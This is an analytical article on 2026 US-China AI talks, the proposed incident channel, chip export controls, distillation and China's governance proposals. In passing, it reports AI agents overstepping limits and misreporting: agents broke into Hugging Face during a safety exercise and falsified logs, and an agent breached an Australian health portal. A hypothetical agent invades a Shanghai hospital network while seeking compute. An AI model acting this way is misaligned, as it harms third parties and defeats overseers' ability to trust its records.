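Xi's state visit to Washington began on 23 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a 25 September article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, reports that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Late that night the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day. Both covered AI in only a few sentences. The wording below comes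 from the Ministry's list and from the White House lines quoted in The Korea Times.

| | Chinese text | White House text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two countries "established" it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |
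| Terminology | "AI" throughout | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" |

Only the difference in dates has a practical effect, because "by November" would allow an earlier meeting and "in November" would not. The Chinese list does not include the agreement on terminology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported the agreement as a joint decision, but Chinese officials still use "AI".

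The similarities are more surprising. After Woodside and Geneva, the American texts were about risk and safety, while the Chinese ones also covered development and cooperation. In September 2026 both governments used the broader phrase "risks and benefits", and neither used the word "safety". This suited Trump, who said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. Neither text names an agency to run the dialogue or the channel.

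On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen, and the session that may not have happened

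Bessent described the dialogue's aims most fully in his speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he confirmed that each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. Six days later the US government announced new limits on Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November as planned.

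The meeting added little in writing to the dialogue. Xi repeated his call for coordination on AI risks. Trump wanted the two countries to cooperate more on farm goods, energy and AI, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. At the same Asia-Pacific summit, he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described afterwards was separate from the dialogue. The Straits Times wrote that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a channel for AI incidents, whose scope and operation remained unclear. That is weaker than the September promise to establish one.

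Experts probably did not hold a separate session in November, since neither government appears to have published any account of one by early December. United Daily News had reported that both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November, and as late as 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as due that month. Caixin published this beside an essay by Gilad Abiri, who wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

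The trade talks make this silence more telling. Officials from the two countries discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry reported on the meeting the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The same ministry had announced the September session on AI. The reported date was also odd for American officials because it was the day after Thanksgiving.

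The experts may have met privately, or their session may have been postponed. The governments may also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The Korea Times interpreted the White House text that way in September. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected has produced no public result so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

### What changes when finance officials lead

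Officials who negotiate tariffs are running the 2026 talks, instead of the diplomats and White House staff who ran the Geneva talks. United Daily News reported that the two sides were also using the trade mechanism to prepare for the next round.

This has advantages. As a vice-premier, He Lifeng has far more authority over the agencies that manage AI than Yang Tao had in Geneva, and Bessent sits in Trump's cabinet. The two men also have other reasons to speak. They discussed rare earths by video in early November with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Either could have raised AI without arranging a special meeting.

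The same arrangement exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. Under the current truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, the United States holds off new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. Each government has complaints about the other's compliance. Before the September summit, American officials had ruled out trading away export controls, according to Sentinel Assam's *Trump Welcomes Xi to White House, Hails ‘Great Friendship’ and Trade Progress*. If the truce collapses, though, the people who would have to keep the AI dialogue going will also be fighting over tariffs. In 2022 China cut off talks on drugs and climate over Taiwan, an unrelated dispute, and AI is much more closely connected to chips. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rules, but Washington had announced them only three days earlier.

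Neither the Treasury nor a vice-premier's office tests AI models or investigates computer intrusions, so both need specialists from elsewhere. They may also find other issues more rewarding. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that agriculture was easier to advance than AI or chips and let both sides show results. Consistent with this, the Board of Trade and its farm group both met in November and announced it.

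It is also unclear who speaks for China. The commerce ministry announced the September session, while the Foreign Ministry published the agreement and answers questions about it. Wang Yi said that the presidents wanted diplomatic channels to play "a coordinating role" while trade and finance departments strengthened their contacts, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a paid Chinese supplement in the Los Angeles Times. That division of work suits planning a meeting better than handling a warning that arrives at night.

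Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity "to reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". The AI dialogue has not reached that point. Nearly every step so far has come from the presidents or from Bessent and He.

### What counts as an incident

The two governments agreed on a channel for "incidents" but did not publish a definition of the term. Bessent's word "serious" is the closest thing to an official threshold. Stephen Wu, an investor who wrote to AFP before the Shenzhen meeting, asked whether "incidents" included "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?"

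Three specialists gave VOA different answers. Paul Triolo advises companies on Chinese technology policy, and Melanie Sisson, like Chan, works at Brookings.

| Specialist | What would trigger a message | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo | An AI agent gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission | Misses harm done by a system that had permission |
| Chan | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts a hospital | Misses an intrusion discovered before it does harm |
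| Sisson | Accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks using AI | Covers so much that it needs a separate threshold |

Triolo's trigger depends on what the system did, and Chan's on how much damage followed. An intrusion could therefore become reportable days earlier under one definition than under the other. Sisson's second category is awkward because a government will not give notice of its own attack, though it could still warn of one by criminals.

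A low threshold would produce a lot of messages. By mid-October, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. If Washington had passed them all on, officials in Beijing would have received a running account of the weaknesses of American AI, and might have stopped reading carefully before a serious case arrived. With a high threshold, the first message would arrive after the damage. Two levels might work better, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and a separate channel taking the worst cases to senior officials. Sisson thinks any incident involving nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

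### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company's AI agent is looking for more computing power while working on a customer's task, and it gets into a Shanghai hospital's network without being asked to. Patient records stop loading. It is eight in the evening in Shanghai and early morning in Washington. For the channel to help, six things have to go right.

1. **Somebody notices.** The hospital sees a breakdown, which looks much like an ordinary criminal attack, and its staff have no easy way to tell whether a person or a program is behind it. The company may be better placed, if its monitoring works. But VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

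2. **The company tells its government.** Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. Existing American deadlines are mostly too slow for this, as California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027. The deadlines also help only if the company knows what its agent has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia is an American ally.

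3. **Officials decide that it counts.** A report to a state agency in California does not reach Beijing unless somebody in Washington forwards it. That person must judge whether one hospital is "serious". They would also want to be sure that the intruder was not an American intelligence operation, and the agencies that know might not answer quickly, or at all.

4. **The message is worth reading.** To be useful it should identify the hospital, the time the agent got in, the company's steps to stop it and an engineer the Chinese can call. Describing how the agent got in would help the hospital most, but it would also show the Chinese government what American agents can do and point out a hole that might exist in other networks. Triolo expects the durability of the channel to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A message with everything sensitive removed might contain little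 more than an apology.

5. **The right person receives it.** Neither government has named an office. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, working through existing safety institutions or new regulators. The United States has a testing centre in the Commerce Department. China's nearest equivalent, CnAISDA, had no staff of its own when Singer and colleagues studied it, and it has no power over a hospital. If the message goes to He Lifeng's office instead, somebody there must find the city's health officials late in the evening and explain it to them.

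6. **The receiver believes it.** Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the AFP article, wrote that it is unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". An attacker would also claim that it was an accident.

The last step is the hardest because better staffing would not solve it. The company could hand over its records of what the customer asked for and what the agent did, but agents have tried to falsify such records, and Chinese investigators might suspect the American government of doing the same. The company could also announce the exact minute it will shut the agent down, so the hospital could check whether the intrusion stops then. This would show that the Americans control the agent, but it would not rule out sabotage, since a saboteur could also stop on request. A history of earlier messages that turned out to be true would help most,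 but a new channel would not have one.

A warning might reach the hospital the same night if every step goes well. But if the company waits for the ordinary legal deadline, the hospital will by then have been without its records for days, and Chinese officials will have formed their own view of who did it.

Chinese regulators have firm control over their companies, so if the incident happened in China, they might learn of it sooner than American regulators would. But Beijing would then have to volunteer an embarrassing fact, and Washington would have to believe it. Washington did not believe China's explanation of its balloon in 2023.

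### The record of hotlines with China

Since the 1990s, the two countries have set up several emergency hotlines, which have a poor record in emergencies and a better one in ordinary times.

| Channel | Agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents' hotline | 1998 | In May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept Bill Clinton's call |
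| Military maritime talks | 1998 | China called them off in August 2022 over Taiwan; the working group met again in April 2024 |
| Secure line between defence ministries | 2008 | China declined an American request for a call after the balloon shootdown in February 2023 |
| Cybercrime hotline | 2015 | The two governments last held the talks it belonged to in 2017 |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication | Promised in September 2026 | Still unfinished in November |

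Something similar happened in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. China considered itself the injured party in 1999, 2001 and 2023, and each time its leaders or ministers were slow to talk or refused to. The Shanghai hospital would be the same kind of case, because an American official would be calling to explain damage that an American system had done in China. Beijing has been least likely to answer in those circumstances.

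The cybercrime hotline is the closest precedent. Barack Obama and Xi agreed that each country would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity coming from its territory, and that officials could use the hotline if a request stalled. On paper, the agreement would have covered much of the hospital example. The arrangement depended on a series of meetings between law-enforcement officials, and once those stopped, nobody in particular was responsible for the hotline.

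Written notices, such as those of missile launches in 2024, have worked better than calls. A duty officer can read a notice whatever the state of relations, and no minister has to take a call from a country he is angry with. An AI channel built around written notices between technical staff would therefore be more likely to work than one built around conversations between leaders, at least for incidents below Sisson's top level. However, a missile launch is easier to give notice of than an AI incident, because the government has planned it and knows the date.

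The military contacts also show how much routine work a channel needs. In addition to the year's maritime talks, officials met in Washington in early November to discuss avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In September, Yang Zhibin, the Chinese general responsible for the Taiwan Strait, met Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, in Canada.

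Despite all this contact, the two militaries have been slow to conclude the memorandum they promised "as soon as possible". In November the South China Morning Post attributed the delay partly to differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Neither government has announced a working group for the AI channel, which has to settle harder questions than the memorandum does, beginning with what counts as an incident.

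McGuire, who is sceptical of most agreements with China on AI, told a panel that the September summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Other specialists who spoke to VOA before Shenzhen would have counted it a success if the two sides had simply told each other about recent incidents and how they judged the risks. OpenAI had already made many of its own incidents public, so the American side could have started with those.

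## Chip controls and model access alongside the talks

Bessent chairs the American side of the AI talks, and his department, the Treasury, also helped produce a chip restriction that China resents. On 16 November 2026, six days after his speech on the dialogue's aims, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule to stop Chinese companies renting large numbers of American AI chips abroad. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, citing Politico, reported that Bessent had personally pushed it through.

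### From buying chips to renting them

Most chip controls issued after the first ones in October 2022 closed a gap in earlier ones. In October 2023 BIS changed the test for a restricted chip from how fast it exchanges data with other chips to its computing power per unit of area, which brought weaker chips under the controls. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 destinations to stop chips reaching China through other countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

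The rules of 2 December 2024 mainly targeted China's ability to make advanced chips itself. BIS added 140 organisations to its Entity List the same day (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024).

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted chip-importing countries into three tiers and put controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Analysts told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Chinese companies were by then renting American chips from cloud providers and building data centres in Malaysia. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That month it also issued guidance that China's commerce ministry called an attempt to ban advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's, worldwide (SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral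 bullying and protectionism'*).

The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own at least a half stake. The administration also loosened some controls. In December 2025 it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip though not the company's best, and it added conditions in January. By mid-May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received one, according to Reuters' *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*.

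The rule of 16 November 2026 covers renting. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of a chip's computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains several further provisions:

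- Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work across several sites.
- A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived also needs permission.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
- The limit does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or viewer sees next.

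Chinese companies may also keep renting from data centres inside the United States, but the rule could still deprive them of much computing power. Before BIS released the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites these estimates and adds that the effect will depend on enforcement.

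### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to the use of an AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking or dangerous biology. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never restricted foreign access to a domestic company's AI models so broadly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026).

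The order did not single out China. Anthropic believed the government acted because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive, a fear among officials that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. But one of the department's two legal grounds was the risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

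MacCarthy and Schonander report that the department relaxed the order on 26 June for selected partners using Mythos 5, and had lifted the controls on Fable 5 by mid-July. The episode was still relevant to the talks with China because the American government had cut off foreign access by letter about four weeks after the Beijing summit. Chinese officials already feared being denied powerful American models, according to Lizzi Lee.

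Chinese institutions had no access to Mythos. Anthropic had left them out of Project Glasswing, through which about 150 organisations in 15 countries use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's chief executive had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they want the subject off the agenda because it has become, in Paul Triolo's phrase, "politically radioactive" in the United States.

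### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training a smaller AI model on the best answers a stronger one gives to developers' questions. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This example is from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

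Developers worldwide use distillation, and it is not illegal in itself. It cannot reproduce everything the teacher model can do, and the student model still needs computing power. But a team short of chips can pay for a difficult answer once and use it many times, so distillation partly makes up for the chip controls. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

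American accusations that Chinese groups were copying US AI models grew through 2026. In February, OpenAI warned lawmakers about DeepSeek, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of extracting its models' abilities on an industrial scale. On 23 April, three weeks before Trump went to Beijing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that groups based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). In September, shortly before the New York talks, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency warned in a joint advisory of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*).

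Commerce Department officials had already raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. In public, Beijing called the accusations groundless and threatened to retaliate if Washington targeted Chinese AI companies, The Business Times reported.

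Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Each account serves its side's interests, since the American one supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one protects the developers' reputation.

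Kratsios and Anthropic also argue that a distilled model can lack the safeguards of the original. A model trained on another model's answers about chemistry might learn the chemistry without learning when to refuse. The two governments could discuss this as a common risk, but after months of American accusations, Chinese officials would probably hear it as another complaint about theft.

### Whether chips belong in safety talks

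China has an obvious reason to link chip controls to the AI talks, as its diplomats did in Geneva. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the controls, which Washington had excluded from the discussion, as the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. In September 2026, when the United States proposed the alert system, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks (*Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

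China does not always press the US to ease its chip controls. Greer said the controls had not come up when the presidents met in Beijing in May. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed this partly to China's growing effort to make its own chips, which had made relief from the controls less urgent. The undelivered H200s fit that explanation, since Greer said it was up to China whether to let them in.

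MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the subjects apart because they want the AI dialogue to lead to parallel action, without bargaining. Members of Congress who want tighter controls could then support the talks. Under the same rule, the United States should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. Beijing would see pressure to restrict China's open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, as an attempt to do so.

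McGuire also wants the controls off the agenda, but his reason is that they could pressure China into a safety agreement. He believes China will not accept real limits on its AI while it has a chance of catching up. In the spring of 2026 he put the American lead at eight months, and he thought much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. In his view, China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some of its own, and would keep to them for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

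That strategy gives some support to the Chinese complaint that Washington is acting in bad faith when it offers safety talks during a technology blockade. Kimmel reported in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (September 2026) that Chinese state media had accused the United States of conflating the two. After the November rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", and the scholar Chen Hong told Global Times that export controls had gone beyond normal trade restrictions. The ministry has also dismissed calls from American technology leaders to pace AI development for safety as "fear-mongering". If the leading country proposes that everyone slow down while it denies its rival chips, the rival has reason to suspect that the proposal protects the lead.

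The suspicion is reasonable, but a government can want both to stay ahead and to avoid an accident. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, yet they agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963. A Chinese hospital would need a warning about a runaway American AI agent whether or not Alibaba could rent chips in Malaysia.

Some American specialists would link the controls to the talks or at least soften them. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argues for considering looser controls in exchange for a safety pact, since the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI. Triolo thinks that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes makes technical talks harder. Anthropic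 takes the opposite view, arguing that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from tighter controls, though that does not make its argument wrong.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, would leave export controls to the economic channels, where officials already discuss them. In 2026 the two sets of talks are not fully separate, because Bessent and He Lifeng run both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. Kimmel's approach may still be useful, since a Chinese negotiator with a complaint about chips can now raise it in another session instead of using the time set aside for AI.

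### Controls and meetings, date by date

If linkage governed the relationship, new controls should have stopped meetings, or meetings should have softened controls. The main steps since 2022 compare with the nearest talks as follows:

| Control step | Nearest talks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first broad chip controls | Bali summit, November 2022 | The summit went ahead |
| 17 October 2023: weaker chips and more countries | Woodside summit, four weeks later | The summit went ahead and the presidents agreed to AI talks |
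| 2 December 2024: chipmaking rules, 140 listings | Lima summit, 16 days earlier | No AI talks were pending, beyond a second round without a date |
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule | None on AI | Washington never enforced it |
| 29 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | Busan summit, a month later | The summit went ahead and Washington suspended the rule for a year |
| 12 June 2026: order on Anthropic's models | New York talks, 20 September | The talks went ahead; Washington had already eased the order |
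| 16 November 2026: rented computing power | Shenzhen summit, three days later | The summit went ahead; the AI session expected that month has left no public trace |

None of these steps is known to have stopped a meeting. Crises over Taiwan, a bombed embassy and a balloon did. Washington's accusations about distillation did not stop one either, although they came shortly before both the Beijing summit and the New York talks.

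The missing session of November 2026 is the one possible exception. Its reported date, 27 November, fell eleven days after the new rule. By then, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" and called the rule contrary to what the leaders had agreed (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). But the same ministry was willing to hold farm talks with the Americans that week, and no official has linked the AI session to the chip rule. Beijing may have held back only the AI talks, or the two governments may not have been ready.

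The summits probably survive new chip controls because China sees Trump as the person most likely to limit those controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions within the American administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. By that reasoning, new controls make a meeting with Trump more valuable to Beijing, but not a meeting of technical experts, who cannot change the chip rules.

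China could also retaliate more effectively by restricting minerals that American manufacturers need than by cancelling AI talks. The trade truce links chips to minerals, which is why the two governments argue about whether the November rule is new. Washington says the rule closes a loophole, which would leave the truce intact, while Guo said it broke the consensus between the two sides.

The Affiliates Rule is the one clear case of meetings softening a control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes the rule's suspension as part of an economic deal, and AI safety played no visible part in it. Trump approved H200 sales to China some weeks later, when no official talks on AI were under way. China has not got any controls relaxed through talks on AI itself, though it tried in Geneva.

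The record only weakly supports McGuire's argument. China did agree to AI talks four weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and its interest grew in 2026 when Mythos showed how far ahead the Americans were. But agreeing to talk is a much smaller step than accepting limits, and in Geneva China responded to the pressure by protesting.

The Shenzhen meeting was also an easy test of the November rule, because the rule had not yet hurt China much. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days from its effective date, expected to be 19 November, to obtain a licence. Chinese customers would therefore start losing rented computing power in February 2027, after the Miami summit and after the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January.

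## China's proposals for international AI governance

China's plan for governing AI worldwide includes its complaint about American chip controls. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. A day earlier, Washington had extended the controls to weaker chips and more countries. In the initiative, China opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", though its officials had presumably written most of the text before the new American rule came out.

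China has put forward something new every year since. In July 2026 it founded an international organisation with its own treaty.

### The 2023 initiative

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has eleven points, most of them addressed to all countries. One is that governments should respect each other's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI products abroad. Under that rule, an American chatbot sold in China would have to follow Chinese censorship rules, and a Chinese chatbot sold in France would have to follow French privacy law. Another is that nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems".

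China also wants AI systems to be tested according to how risky they are. It asks developers to make their models easier to explain and keep them under human control. It says every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop AI, and that poorer countries should get help.

The initiative is vaguest about who would carry out its proposals. In it, China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about a new international institution, but does not describe the institution's powers or set any deadlines.

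Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", which causes some confusion in translation. The English version of the initiative puts "equal emphasis on development and security", while later texts use "safety" more often. An official who says *anquan* may mean a model that escapes its makers' control, a stolen database or a rumour that causes unrest, and Chinese documents on AI deal with all three.

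### 2024: a declaration and a training plan

The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every summer, is both a trade fair and a diplomatic event. The July 2024 conference produced the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). Many of the declaration's sentences begin "We agree", but it has no list of signatories, so it is hard to tell who agreed.

The declaration covers more everyday matters than the initiative, such as AI's effect on jobs and its use in schools, hospitals and elderly care. It encourages governments to set up risk-based testing and ethics reviews "in light of their national conditions", which leaves each government to decide how strict to be. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) describes the declaration as a way to extend and implement the 2023 initiative. The declaration did extend the initiative,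 but it did not commit anyone to specific steps.

China made a practical offer in September 2024, when Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in New York. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries get the computing power, data and trained people they need to use AI. China had already steered a resolution on the subject through the UN General Assembly that summer. In the plan, it promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025, a commitment specific enough for other governments to check.

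### 2025: a work plan for everybody

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Shanghai conference published on 26 July 2025, is longer and more specific. Its thirteen points contain different requests for different groups:

- Governments should assess AI risks promptly, manage systems according to their risk, and regularly check the safety of AI used in public services.
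- Leading AI countries should help developing ones with data centres, joint laboratories and training.
- Companies from different countries should talk to each other about applications, ethics and safety.
- Standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, should agree on technical standards.
- The UN should quickly start two new bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it.

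Only the tenth point is mainly about safety. In it, China asks for a "widely recognized safety governance framework", ways to trace the misuse of AI services, shared information about threats, and plans for emergencies. The incident channel that Beijing and Washington agreed on in September 2026 does some of this for the two countries. Washington had proposed that channel, but Beijing had called for something similar in writing fourteen months earlier.

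China also wants "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept safety tests done in another. If these worked, a Chinese company could sell its model in Kenya or Brazil based on a test done in Shanghai. The proposal is reasonable because duplicate tests are wasteful, but the countries accepting a test would need to trust whoever ran it.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that month that it hoped to use the "first mover advantage of China, especially Shanghai" to build consensus and promote practical cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found the proposal "light on logistical and administrative details".

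Beijing continued to promote its proposals that autumn. On 23 September it launched the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), on using AI for economic and social development. Two days later, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) praised the UN resolution creating the two new bodies. On 1 November, two days after meeting Trump in Busan, Xi himself promoted WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea.

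### What stayed the same and what changed

The three main texts have the same core, though the wording has shifted.

| Theme | October 2023 initiative | July 2024 declaration | July 2025 action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Talks under the UN about a new institution | "the main channel" | "the main channel", with two new UN bodies |
| Developing countries | More say, equal rights, assistance | More say, and cooperation among themselves | Data centres, laboratories and training |
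| Sovereignty | Suppliers obey local law and do not interfere in politics | Also respect for local religion, culture and values | Respect for sovereignty and "developmental differences" |
| Open source | Technology available to the public "under open-source terms" | Shared research resources and technology transfer | International open-source communities; open flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
| Blocs and barriers | Against "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | "avoid technical barriers" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
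| Development and security | "equal emphasis" | Development "while ensuring safety" | One point in thirteen mainly on safety |
| Control of AI | AI "always remains under human control" | "human decision-making and supervision" | "controllability" |

China's criticism of American policy grew milder. The 2025 plan does not oppose blocs or coercive measures and expresses only a wish to remove barriers. The milder wording suits a text meant for many governments, some of which also buy American chips. Xi continued the argument in speeches, warning in July 2026 against stretching the idea of national security in AI and against putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report on the conference.

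In 2025 China qualified its promise of openness, asking for free movement only of "non-sensitive" technology. Each government can decide what is sensitive, and the US government would say that its chip controls follow the same principle.

The passages on human control also became weaker, which is a little surprising because Chinese experts were paying more attention to the danger at the time. The 2025 plan uses only "controllability", a word that could apply to any machine. Xi returned to the stronger phrase in 2026.

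China's emphasis on sovereignty limits the rest of its proposals. None of the three texts provides for inspectors, penalties or any other means of checking what a country does with AI. A government that insists on choosing its own rules can share information and attend courses, but it will not easily accept outside examination of its most advanced models, and China has not asked other countries to do so.

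### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) counts 29 founding countries, including China. Some press reports give 28, probably because they leave China out. One is from the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az, which relayed the figure from the Brussels newsletter Rapporteur.

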